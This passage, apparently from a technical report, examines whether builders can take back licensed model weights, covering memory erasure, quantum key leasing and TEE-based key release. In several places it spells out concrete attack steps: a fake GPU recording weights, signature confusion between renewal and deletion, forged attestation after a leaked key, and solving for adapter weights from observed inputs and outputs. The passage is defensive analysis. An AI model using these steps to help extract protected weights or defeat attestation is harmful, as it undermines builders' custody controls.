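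6. The verifier receives the same replies as before and accepts them. But b has never received or sent m, and still has its old data.

The printed proof passes over random values that b generates itself, but b can send those to c too, so the conclusion stands.

A longer nonce or a better hash makes no difference, because the argument holds for any messages. For company A, c could be the next server in the rack. Step 3 would fail if b's keys were in hardware that A couldn't read, but then the builder would again be relying on trusted hardware.

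Trujillo-Rasua shows how the attack works against a strengthened version of SPEED, an earlier erasure protocol. The dishonest device gives its key to an accomplice, which completes the exchange and sends a correct MAC even though the device has not erased its memory. One accomplice can do this for many devices.

### Keeping the helper at a distance

The accomplice in the proof has to be close by, so Trujillo-Rasua considers a "distant attacker", a Dolev-Yao intruder that is always at least a distance δ from the verifier. The device under test may still be dishonest, but all its accomplices are at least that far away.

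The verifier can exploit this by timing a reply, since no signal travels faster than light. In Trujillo-Rasua's protocol, the device and the verifier share a key k:

1. The device sends a nonce N₁.
2. The verifier returns its own nonce N₂ and a MAC of both nonces, which shows that the request to erase is genuine.
3. The verifier starts a clock and sends a challenge C.
4. The device replies with r = h(k, N₁, N₂, C).
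5. The verifier accepts if r is correct and arrived within a time limit Δ.

If signals travel at speed v, a reply that arrives within time Δ must come from at most vΔ/2 away. For radio and a limit of one microsecond, this is 150 metres.

Trujillo-Rasua used Tamarin to prove the part of the argument that doesn't involve time or distance. Between the challenge and the verifier's receipt of r, either b sent r or, if b is dishonest, another dishonest participant did. A proof by hand then uses the time limit to rule out the other participant whenever δ ≥ vΔ/2.

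A builder in another city could not use this protocol over the internet. With a round trip of ten milliseconds, the reply could come from up to 1,500 kilometres away, so any server in A's data centre could send it. The verifier would have to be right beside the machine, with all of A's other computers outside the radius. Trujillo-Rasua has places like a private room in mind.

### How much can the device hide?

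The reply r is a short hash, so the protocol as written doesn't fill any memory. Trujillo-Rasua also describes a practical version in which the device stores a large random structure and answers timed one-bit questions about it. If the structure is about one kilobyte, a device that leaves out roughly a tenth of it has a 0.58 probability of passing 48 questions and a probability of about 0.0002 of passing 768.

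*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw, Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on this version. As the questions proceed, the device can work out which parts of the structure can't come up again soon and discard them. The symbolic analysis missed the attack because it can't measure how much memory an attacker uses or how likely the attacker is to succeed.

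Bursuc and colleagues therefore use a model with probabilities, in which the attacker consists of the device itself and a distant conspirator with unlimited memory and computing power. Between questions, the conspirator can put anything in the device's memory. Once a question arrives, the device must answer without the conspirator's help, because there is no time for the two to communicate.

In their simplest protocol, the verifier fills the device's memory with random blocks and then asks for randomly chosen blocks, one at a time. A device missing a fraction f of the blocks answers all r requests correctly with probability about (1 − f)ʳ, though the exact bound is somewhat higher.

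| Share of the memory kept back | Approximate chance of passing 71 questions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 49% |

Two other protocols send less data. The verifier sends a short seed, from which the device calculates a large set of hashes that depend on one another. If the device doesn't store a hash, it takes too long to recalculate it. The proofs for these two protocols treat the hash function as perfectly random. None of the three protocols uses secret keys, so somebody has to identify the device in another way, such as by looking at it.

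*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away as the verifier. The table gives the total times for four of the protocols on two of the devices, using the fastest hash function for each.

| Protocol | Secure against distant help | Share erased | 2 KB on the FR5994 | 8 KB on the CC2652 |
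|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, with a MAC | No | All, but without a formal proof | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random blocks | Yes | 90% | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, hashes | Yes | 90% | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, hashes (lighter version) | Yes | 90% | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

The 90% figure is for 71 questions and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes. Raising it to 99% would take hundreds of questions. The fastest protocol on the CC2652 took 1.3 seconds, but its proof guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues left out Trujillo-Rasua's 2019 protocol because its specification was too abstract to implement.

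These experiments erased a few kilobytes, but a server may have 30 terabytes of disks. The larger size is manageable, since 30 terabytes of random data would cross a 10-gigabit link in 6 hours and 40 minutes. Timing is a harder problem because reading a random block from a solid-state disk typically takes around 100 microseconds, and the verifier has to allow at least that long. In that time, an accomplice with the data in fast memory could reply from almost 15 kilometres away.

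### A second disk

Suppose the builder solves these problems, and its engineer stands beside company A's server with no other machine within range. The server could still pass the test if A had copied the weights to another disk the day before and put that disk in a drawer.

The server erased its memory, so the proof is correct and meets the definition of secure erasure. But A can still run the model from a copy on another device. The definition covers only device b, whereas revocation requires that no device still has W.

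Testing more devices helps only if the builder has a complete list of them, and the list has to come from A. The builder would also have to test them all at the same time. If it tested a hundred servers one after another, A could move the weights from an untested server to one that had already passed.

Even on the tested disk, someone with physical access might still recover old data after erasure. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested protocols that aim only to remove malware, and they distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction of data, which has to withstand advanced forensic techniques.

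### Why ordinary data cannot be returned

Quantum cryptographers have studied a more general version of the problem, in which a customer returns a program and the owner checks that the customer can no longer run it. In *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions*, Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) call this clearly unachievable with classical information (ordinary bits), because nobody can prevent the customer from keeping a copy.

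Whatever the test, A can duplicate everything on its machine before returning the program, then follow the return procedure honestly with the original. The builder receives exactly the messages that an honest customer would have sent, so it cannot tell A from one, and A still has the duplicate. A TEE prevents this only to the extent that its hardware stops A from making the duplicate.

Unlike classical data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. In 2009, Scott Aaronson used this idea to define quantum copy protection. The owner encodes a program as a quantum state that the customer can run but nobody can turn into two working programs.

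Copy protection has proved very hard to achieve, so *Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) proposed a weaker goal. The owner encodes a program C as a quantum state and gives the state to a customer, who can evaluate C on any input using an official program called Run. When the lease ends, the customer returns the state and the owner checks it. A scheme is secure if no customer can return a state that passes the check while keeping another state that Run can still use to compute C.

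The condition about Run is an important weakness. Ananth and La Placa give the example of pirated office software that matters to its maker only if it works on the maker's own operating system. A company that has kept a model's weights can write its own software to run them, so this guarantee would be of little use to the model's builder.

The functions covered are also very simple. A point function returns 1 for a single secret input and 0 for all others, like a program that checks a password. A compute-and-compare function performs a calculation on its input and returns 1 only if the result equals a secret value. Ananth and La Placa's scheme for these functions relies on several unproven cryptographic assumptions. Broadbent and colleagues showed how to lease the same kind of functions without such assumptions. Their scheme is secure even against a customer who doesn't use the official program,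 but the leased program occasionally gives a wrong answer.

### Leasing a decryption key

Later work leases decryption keys, which are more useful. The basic scheme in *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (Agrawal, Kitagawa and colleagues, 2023) uses a superposition, a quantum state that combines several possibilities until somebody measures it.

1. The owner creates two ordinary decryption keys, k₀ and k₁, and leases the state (|0, k₀⟩ + |1, k₁⟩)/√2, an equal combination of the two.
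2. Anyone who sends the customer a message encrypts it twice, so that either key can decrypt it.
3. The customer decrypts with both keys in superposition. Both give the same message, so reading it doesn't reveal which key was used, and the state survives.
4. At the end of the lease, the customer returns the state, and the owner checks that it is still an equal combination.

A dishonest customer can measure the state to get either k₀ or k₁ as ordinary bits, which it can copy. But measuring destroys the combination, and what remains passes the owner's check only half the time. If reading a message requires 20 such states, a customer that measures all of them passes about once in a million attempts. The security definition, unlike the one for software leasing, lets a dishonest customer use any program it likes after the return.

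*Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (Chardouvelis, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for the owner to have a quantum computer. The customer still needs one, but the two sides exchange only ordinary bits. To end the lease, the customer destroys the key and sends a certificate that the owner can check. The security proof assumes that the learning with errors problem is hard even for quantum computers.

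Real quantum hardware makes errors, so a strict check would reject honest customers. A lenient check can be worse. If the owner sends the same one-bit message under many leased keys and forgives one faulty certificate, a customer can destroy all the keys but one and go on reading every message. *Error-tolerant secure key leasing for quantum decryption keys in public-key encryption* (Xu and Takeuchi, 2026) avoids this by spreading the message over the keys with an error-correcting code and calculating how many errors the owner can safely forgive. Xu and Takeuchi describe their scheme as the first to tolerate such errors.

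A leased key, like any new key, could protect a future version of the model, W′, but not weights that A has already decrypted. Accordingly, the security definition of Agrawal and colleagues covers only messages encrypted after the customer has returned the key.

A related technique, certified deletion, lets a customer prove that it has destroyed an encrypted quantum message. After that, even somebody who obtains the key can't read the message. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) explains that certified deletion revokes access to data, while key leasing revokes the ability to compute a function. But certified deletion, too, is useful only if the customer hasn't decrypted the weights yet.

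### From password checks to a neural network

To take back a model that a customer has been using, the builder would have to lease the function infer(W, x), so that the customer could get answers without ever having the weights W as ordinary bits. No known scheme does this for a neural network.

One obstacle is that a program's answers reveal information about the function it computes. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022), a survey, explains that copy protection is impossible for a program that somebody can learn efficiently from its inputs and outputs. A pirate can run the protected program, learn it and give the result to others. Ananth and La Placa note that the same applies to leasing. A password checker is safe from this because almost every guess returns 0, but a language model's answers reveal a lot. The formal result may not cover large language models, because a model trained on another's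 answers usually only approximates it.

Under certain cryptographic assumptions, Ananth and La Placa constructed functions that are impossible to lease even though nobody can learn them efficiently from their outputs. No leasing method can therefore work for every unlearnable program, so researchers have to find schemes for particular classes of functions.

*Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) reports that researchers have achieved one form of copy protection for all puncturable functions, whose descriptions can be altered to hide the output at a chosen input. But nobody has proved full copy protection without an idealised model, even for point functions. Broadbent and colleagues' version for point functions assumes that one of the two people using the split program is honest.

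The hardware for these schemes is even further away. The customer must evaluate the leased function on a quantum computer without disturbing the state that makes it work. For a language model, this would mean running a network, perhaps with a trillion parameters, in superposition for every word of an answer. Xu and Takeuchi are still trying to lease a single decryption key in a way that withstands hardware errors.

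## How do current schemes tie weights to approved hardware?

No quantum computer can run a language model yet, so builders who want to take a model back from a customer's machine rely on TEEs, which serve as the tamper-resistant tag. The weights stay encrypted on disks and networks, and only an approved runtime inside a TEE can obtain the key k.

This restores most of what the ownership proofs assume about a tag. The runtime takes part in every query, so it can refuse one. It also holds the secret that makes the file usable and can overwrite that secret. Copies of the encrypted file do no harm because none runs on its own. But any number of TEEs can hold k at the same time, whereas there is only one tag. If the builder promises company B exclusive use of the weights, that promise depends on the key broker's records of where it has sent k.

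### Protecting the processor and the GPU

A modern server processor can run a whole virtual machine (VM) inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts the VM's memory and isolates it from the host and from the hypervisor, the program that manages VMs. Software inside the VM runs as usual.

Intel's older SGX isolates only part of one program. In *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves*, Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn (2023) compare it with AMD's SEV, which isolates a VM. With SGX, developers have less code to trust but usually have to redesign their software. SEV runs ordinary software unchanged, but developers have to trust a whole operating system inside the VM. AMD later added SEV-ES, which encrypts the processor's registers whenever control passes to untrusted software, and then SEV-SNP,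 which also protects against tampering.

Large models also need a GPU. Cai and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large took 7.1 seconds to answer a query on an ordinary GPU and 69.1 seconds inside a processor's TEE. Llama-3.2-1B took 5.2 seconds on the GPU and 86.2 seconds in the TEE. Both models are tiny by current standards. If the GPU has no protection of its own, the weights leave the TEE in plaintext when the processor sends them to the GPU.

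NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a design in which the weights become readable only inside an approved VM and a protected GPU session. Fortanix, a security company, has a similar product that supports NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with processors that have Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a scheme in which the weights are in a locked software package, and the model's provider releases the key only after checking the TEE. Before sending private data, the customer also checks that the TEE runs the agreed model and software.

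Under NVIDIA's design, the platform operator keeps the machines available but receives neither the model key nor the plaintext weights. The operator can still cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the VM. A separate key-release authority applies the builder's policy and by default doesn't administer the machines.

According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the things that must still be trusted include the processor, the GPU, the firmware of both, Intel's attestation service, the process that builds the VM's software, and the software itself. A symbolic model would treat all of these as honest, although any of them can have flaws.

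### How a verifier checks a report

In the example protocol, the broker already knew which key belonged to each machine. A real verifier starts from the manufacturer's public key and follows a chain of signatures. Antonino and colleagues describe a simplified version of Intel's procedure for SGX. The procedure uses a quoting enclave, a trusted program that signs reports for other programs on the same machine.

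1. During setup, Intel checks the quoting enclave and issues the certificate (pk(q), id, sign(⟨pk(q), id⟩, s)). Here q is the quoting enclave's private key, id identifies the machine, and s is Intel's private key.
2. The program that wants a report supplies some data d of its choice. The quoting enclave returns the quote (m, p, d, sign(⟨m, p, d⟩, q)), where m is the program's measurement and p describes the platform.
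3. The verifier checks the certificate with Intel's public key and the quote with pk(q).
4. It compares m and d with the values it expects.

In a protocol for weights, d contains the broker's nonce n and the runtime's public key E. If E is missing from d, company A can use the key-swapping attack against the example protocol. The value id lets the broker tie a licence to one machine, as the `Release` rule does.

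SEV-SNP and TDX let any party check a report in this way, whereas earlier versions of SEV let only one designated party do so. The GPU supplies separate evidence. OPAQUE, a company that specialises in TEEs, lists Intel's and AMD's root certificates and an NVIDIA attestation service as the final authorities in slides about its own platform.

Two genuine reports can still mislead the broker if they come from different machines. Suppose the broker checks only that both reports contain n, and the runtime doesn't check the GPU it is using:

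1. Company A starts the approved runtime in a genuine TEE, but connects it to a device that imitates a GPU and records what it receives.
2. A passes n to a genuine GPU in another machine and obtains a valid report.
3. A sends the broker the runtime's report and the other machine's GPU report, and the broker releases k.
4. The runtime decrypts W and loads it onto the false GPU, which records it.

To prevent this, the runtime can authenticate its own GPU and include that GPU's identity in d.

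### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer", whereas earlier products of this kind protected the customer. WCM is an open specification that has not yet reached version 1.0, and it comes with a Python toolkit. According to Pogorelec and to Siddique's own article for the Agentic AI Foundation, it works as follows:

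1. The builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence that the broker must demand.
2. The runtime asks the broker for a challenge, and the broker issues a new one that works only once.
3. The runtime returns evidence from the processor and, if the policy requires it, from the GPU. The evidence ties together the challenge, the runtime's measurement and a new transport key.
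4. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, the freshness of the evidence and whether anyone has revoked part of it. It also checks that the manifest approves the measurement.
5. The broker encrypts the model key with the transport key, so only that runtime can read it.
6. The runtime renews its authorisation at set intervals.
7. If it fails to renew in time, it must stop answering queries and wipe the model key.

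The transport key serves the same purpose as E in the example protocol. An intruder who relays someone else's evidence receives a sealed key that it can't open.

The broker must store the identity of the approved manifest in advance, as the one in OPAQUE's public example does. Otherwise, company A could write a manifest that approves its own software, sign it with two keys of its own, and send it with the request, and every signature would be valid.

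The choice of custodian matters just as much, because one that answers to company A could keep renewing the authorisation after the builder wants it to end, or hand over the model key. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't cover.

To end access, the runtime has to erase the model key, the plaintext weights, and the private half of the transport key, as in the example protocol. The lease has no definite limit without a trustworthy clock. Siddique leaves it to the team that deploys WCM to find a suitable one and to connect the renewal rule to the part of the program that answers queries.

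Any change to the serving software changes its measurement, so even a security patch stops the broker from releasing the key until a manifest approves the new version. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments with Keylime, an open-source attestation system, in which unexpected operating-system updates made attestation fail. For a licensed model, such a false alarm could cut off a paying customer. The same experiments also revealed five ways for an attacker to avoid detection.

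### What the 91 test cases cover

OPAQUE's public example shows how the broker decides whether to release a key. In Siddique's run, the runtime first reported an approved measurement, and the broker released the key. The runtime then reported a different measurement with a new challenge, and the broker refused because the manifest didn't list that measurement. The example contains no weights, and it uses a placeholder key and synthetic evidence generated in software. The broker and the runtime both run in one ordinary Python process.

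WCM's test suite has 91 cases at four levels, covering signatures on manifests (32 cases), the decision to release a key (37), the runtime's behaviour afterwards (12), and the lineage of derived models (10). The reference software passes all 91, which the Agentic AI Foundation article describes as a self-test without independent certification. The tests of processor evidence use synthetic certificate roots in place of Intel's or AMD's, and the suite doesn't check the GPU's cryptography.

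OPAQUE also reports running the key exchange on real hardware. According to Pogorelec, it used an NVIDIA H100 and AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. These runs go further than the public tests because they involve genuine chips, but a cloud server is an easier case than a machine in the customer's own building. OPAQUE also built the toolkit twice, independently, and the two builds matched across 5,948 files. This is useful for attestation because a reviewer can tie a measurement to particular source code only if the same code always produces the same files.

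One limit Pogorelec reports is that an attacker who extracts a signing key from the hardware can produce valid signatures that the broker can't distinguish from the hardware's own. In the example protocol, an intruder with the key a could sign a report for its own public key and receive k. OPAQUE cites published research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

None of these tests is a symbolic proof. A passing test shows that the code gave the right result for an input somebody thought to try. A symbolic proof covers every trace of a model of the protocol, but not the code itself.

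If a programmer forgot to include the transport key in the signed evidence, the broker would still reject a wrong measurement, an old challenge and a bad signature, so tests of those cases would pass. Only a test that swaps the transport key would fail. Tamarin could find the swap without being told to look for it, because its intruder can replace any unsigned part of a message.

Even if the evidence is complete, the broker might compare only the first eight characters of each measurement. The proof would still hold, because the formal model compares whole terms. A test using two different measurements with the same first eight characters could catch the mistake.

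Message order is also hard to test. A key release in WCM takes four messages: a request, a challenge, the evidence and the sealed key. Even if no intruder changes or repeats a message, two such runs can interleave in 70 ways and three in 34,650. Many of these orders are harmless, but 91 test cases can't cover them all.

### Revoking an add-on with AegisProto

The system that Cai and colleagues presented in December 2025 protects adapters rather than a whole model. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that contain a data provider's specialised knowledge. TEEs hold the adapters, while the main model runs on an ordinary GPU. A protocol called AegisProto manages each TEE from preparation to final erasure.

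Every TEE starts from the same published software, which anyone can rebuild bit for bit from the source code. Before loading an adapter, its owner agrees on a plan with the company operating the server. The plan names the owner, the main model and the clients who may use the adapter, and can limit each client by time or number of requests. A hash of the plan goes into the TEE's signed report. The owner then sends the adapter over an encrypted channel whose key depends on the software's measurement and the plan's hash, so a TEE with the wrong software or plan can't decrypt it.

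The owner can revoke a single client by sending a signed update. The TEE then rejects that client's requests and issues a new report with the hash of the changed plan. If the owner withdraws the adapter itself, the TEE's erasure routine overwrites all memory that may hold adapters, permission lists or intermediate results. The final report with the revocation marker goes to the owner and any clients who lose access.

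In the experiments, accuracy on three language tasks stayed within about one percentage point of the best unprotected version. The average time per query rose from 7.1 to 12.0 seconds for GPT-2 Large and from 5.2 to 8.3 seconds for Llama-3.2-1B. Cai and colleagues write that the TEE erases an adapter "in seconds", but they report no experiment in which they revoked one, searched the memory for traces of it or tried to fake the final report.

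The design also appears to have a leak that the final report can't reveal. At each layer where the adapter is active, the GPU sends a list of numbers x to the TEE, which returns

y = ΔW · x,

where ΔW is the adapter's contribution to that layer's weights. The operator controls the GPU, so it sees both x and y. This function is linear, and anyone with enough pairs can solve for ΔW. If X contains as many independent inputs as the layer is wide, and Y contains the matching answers, then

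ΔW = Y · X⁻¹,

apart from rounding errors. GPT-2 Large is 1,280 numbers wide, and the model produces a new x for each word or word fragment. A few pages of text might therefore be enough to reconstruct a layer's adapter. The operator could do this before the revocation and keep the result, and the TEE would later erase its own copy and send a truthful report. The published security analysis doesn't discuss this attack.

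An analyst using a symbolic model could easily miss it too. If they wrote the TEE's answer as a one-way function of the adapter and x, like `infer` in the example protocol, the tool would prove that the operator never learns the adapter.

### What symbolic analysis has established about attestation

Researchers have used symbolic tools to analyze attestation protocols since at least 2009. In *An Analysis of the CAVES Attestation Protocol using CPSA*, Ramsdell, Guttman and colleagues (2009) added logical formulas to the protocol's steps to state what each participant relies on and guarantees. They then used the Cryptographic Protocol Shape Analyzer to show that the protocol's runs met these goals.

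Antonino and colleagues have the result closest to key release for weights. In their protocol, an SGX enclave starts an SEV VM, checks its report and sends it secrets. The enclave then attests the VM to other parties. They used Tamarin to prove that SGX reports are authentic, that the secrets sent to the VM stay secret, and that outsiders can rely on the reports about the VM. The secrecy result corresponds to the secrecy of k.

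These proofs cover any number of participants and sessions. They allow the intruder to run its own programs beside the trusted enclave and to extract keys from other machines. But they assume that the machines in the session are intact and that nobody rolls the enclave back to an earlier state. When a builder licenses weights, company A holds the machine that must be intact. The three goals also cover only the delivery of secrets and the truth of reports, not taking a secret back.

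Another group of protocols combines attestation with TLS, the standard that protects web connections. Sasaki and colleagues describe RA-TLS, in which an SGX program puts its attestation report inside the certificate it presents when a connection starts. The other side can then check the software and agree on encryption keys in a single exchange, which leaves less room for mistakes than running the two procedures separately.

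RA-TLS doesn't cover the ordinary program that calls the TEE, so a malicious program can call a genuine TEE and alter its inputs and outputs, or call its functions in an unexpected order. PRA-TLS, published in October 2026, adds a background program that measures the caller at startup and while it runs. A TPM, a separate security chip, signs these measurements. Sasaki and colleagues used Tamarin to verify that PRA-TLS meets their security requirements, but their attack model excludes a compromised Linux kernel. This is a major limitation because SGX is meant to work even when the operating system is hostile. If company A administers the machine, it has ample opportunity to look for kernel weaknesses.

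Attestation also has to cover the parts inside a machine. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, lets a computer authenticate components such as hard drives, whose firmware an attacker may have changed. In 2025, researchers using Tamarin found attacks on SPDM. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) measured the protocol's effect on the speed of an experimental hard drive. Protecting the data could greatly reduce the top speed of long sequential transfers, such as reading a weights file, but had a negligible effect on mixed random reads and writes.

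*TNIC* (2025) presents a trusted network card and uses Tamarin to check how the card starts up, receives its configuration and attests itself to its vendor. One of the lemmas, which Tamarin proved in 26 steps, is that an honest run can finish.

*LIRA-V* (2021) describes a protocol in which two small devices attest each other. Scyther found no attack on the secrecy of the reports and session keys, or on non-injective agreement. The paper presents non-injective agreement as protection against replay. That claim is too strong, because replaying a message such as "stopped, licence 7" doesn't violate the property. The protocol may still resist replay for other reasons.

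Several current products use Intel TDX. Antonino and colleagues wrote in May 2023, more than three years ago, that researchers had not yet fully examined the attestation of TDX or SEV-SNP.

Nobody appears to have published a symbolic proof of a complete weight-custody protocol, from the signed policy to the final erasure. OPAQUE's published evidence for WCM consists of tests and hardware runs, and the case for AegisProto's security is a prose argument. Separate proofs of the parts would not be enough because, as Antonino and colleagues point out, combining secure protocols doesn't automatically produce a secure one.

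For example, suppose a runtime renews its lease by signing the broker's nonce n, and confirms a deletion by signing the nonce r from the order to stop. The signed terms are sign(⟨'ok', n⟩, a) and sign(⟨'ok', r⟩, a). Each exchange works on its own, but together they allow an attack:

1. The broker sends the order to stop, with the nonce r.
2. The intruder blocks the order and gives r to the runtime as if it were a renewal challenge.
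3. The runtime signs ⟨'ok', r⟩ and keeps answering queries.
4. The broker accepts the signature as confirmation of the deletion.

The runtime keeps working until its lease expires, while the broker treats the weights as deleted. Putting a label such as `'renew'` or `'deleted'` inside every signed message fixes this. Antonino and colleagues do so throughout their model and software.

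## What happens when the trusted hardware or its software fails?

A TEE can replace a tamper-resistant tag only if the machine's owner can't break into it. In licensing, Company A owns the machine, so it normally has physical access and can work on it undisturbed. However, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that server TEEs are meant for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security.

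### Attacks on the memory

Most of the recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but in current server TEEs this encryption has two weaknesses. It is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognise repeated values. It also lacks freshness, so the processor can't detect when an older ciphertext has replaced the latest one. According to Chuang and colleagues, the earlier version of SGX for PCs had stronger protection, which Intel gave up to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

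WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. TEE.fail extended the method to newer memory and obtained the key that certifies a machine's other attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues used that key to sign attestation reports for arbitrary software outside any TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own workload ran without protection.

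Battering RAM redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt or replay encrypted data, according to The Hacker News (2025). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that makes selected memory writes disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. *Mior* (2026) presents an attack on AMD processors that needs no interposer, only control of the machine's own software.

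| Attack | Published | Cost | Systems | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD VM |
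| Mior | September 2026 | Software only | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to VM memory, and forged reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, VM memory and forged reports |

The attacks are also quick. WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs.

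The manufacturers don't dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. KU Leuven, where some of Battering RAM's designers work, likewise says the weakness that attack exploits lies in the hardware architecture and can't easily be fixed.

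This position is reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's guards. It doesn't help a builder, whose main adversary is the operator.

The proposed remedies have the same limitation. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or releasing secrets only to listed processors in known locations. The Ritual essay describes an Intel scheme where an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. For a server on A's premises, that statement would only confirm that A controls it. The builder could require someone else to host the server, but many customers ask for local models because they want to control the infrastructure.

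### A leaked attestation key as a rule

In the example protocol, a is the signing key in the machine's hardware. One new rule represents WireTap or TEE.fail:

```
rule LeakHardwareKey:
  [ !Hardware(a) ]
  --[ Leaked(a) ]->
  [ Out(a) ]
```

If A's licence is active, the intruder can now obtain the weights without running the approved software at all:

1. The broker sends a new nonce n.
2. The intruder picks a private key i and signs ⟨'ok', 'attest', n, pk(i)⟩ with a.
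3. The broker finds the right measurement, the right nonce and a valid signature. It encrypts k with pk(i).
4. The intruder decrypts the message, obtains k and uses it to decrypt W.

A valid signature shows only that the signer had the signing key `a`. Before the leak, only the hardware had `a`, and it put `'ok'` only in reports about the approved runtime. The broker could therefore conclude that a genuine runtime had created the public key in the report. After the leak, the intruder can sign a report that contains `'ok'` and any public key.

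Of the five properties proved earlier, *attested release* and *key secrecy* fail in this trace. *True confirmation* also fails, because the intruder can answer an order to stop by signing ⟨'ok', 'deleted', r⟩ while the runtime keeps running. *No late release* still holds, since it depends only on the broker's record of licences. *No use after deletion* holds too, but it covers only the approved runtime, which A no longer needs.

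The example broker expects a report from a specific machine. If it accepted one from any genuine processor, A could buy a second-hand server, extract its key and leave the licensed machine untouched. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related problem in systems that combine attestation with TLS. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. None of them stopped an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The article attributes the flaw to the protocol checking which software is running but not where the server is.

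### What is a proof "unless this key leaks" worth?

Analysts usually add a leak rule like the one above and then weaken the property to allow for it. For key secrecy, the result is:

Made(W, k)@h ∧ K(k)@t ⇒ ∃l, a, n, E, i, j: Leaked(a)@i ∧ Released(l, a, n, E)@j ∧ i < j < t.

If the intruder learns k, a machine's attestation key must have leaked before the broker released k to that machine. The proof follows the earlier one. To read k, the intruder needs the private key that matches E. If the attestation key had not leaked when the broker released k, the approved runtime must have created E, and the runtime never sends out its private key.

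This is more informative than a proof without the leak rule because it shows which leaks matter and when. A leak from an unlicensed machine does no harm here. A leak after the licence has ended is also harmless, because the broker won't release k again and a can't decrypt old messages. If the broker instead encrypted k directly with the machine's long-term key, a later leak would expose every message the intruder had recorded.

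The exception for true confirmation is simpler:

Revoked(l, a)@i ∧ Confirmed(l, a)@j ⇒ (∃e, d: Deleted(a, e)@d ∧ i < d < j) ∨ (∃t < j: Leaked(a)@t).

A careless exception can make such a proof almost useless. Suppose the analyst proves key secrecy only for traces in which no machine's key ever leaks. Researchers have extracted keys from real machines, so the theorem would not apply to the conditions under which the builder sells its licences. The proofs by Antonino and colleagues make a narrower exception, which covers only the machines in the session, but in a licensing session those include the machine A owns.

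A protocol whose proof excludes interposer attacks still protects the builder from outsiders, because a thief who steals encrypted disks or attacks over the network can't easily attach an interposer to A's server. Against A itself, the weights are secure only if A is unwilling to spend about $1,000 and an hour or so, which is very little compared with the value of a frontier model.

The number of customers matters as well, because every licensee receives the same W. If the builder licenses 1,000 machines, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking its key in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

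1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The 0.1% chance is invented, but the calculation shows why an exception that seems remote for one machine may not be remote for a whole product. Giving each licensee a different encryption key wouldn't change this, since each key would still decrypt the same weights.

### False reports from genuine hardware

DDRop can produce a false report without extracting any key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a VM with software of their own choosing and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. The hardware then signed a report containing the false measurement. The corresponding rule is:

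```
rule ForgedMeasurement:
  [ !Hardware(a), In(data) ]
  --[ Forged(a) ]->
  [ Out(sign(<'ok', data>, a)) ]
```

If `data` contains the intruder's own public key, the broker sends k to the intruder, just as it does after a key leak. The same three properties fail. The theorem that every loss of k is due to a `Leaked` event is also false now, because no key has leaked. The analyst has to add `Forged` to the theorem's exceptions, but would have had no reason to do so before somebody thought of this attack.

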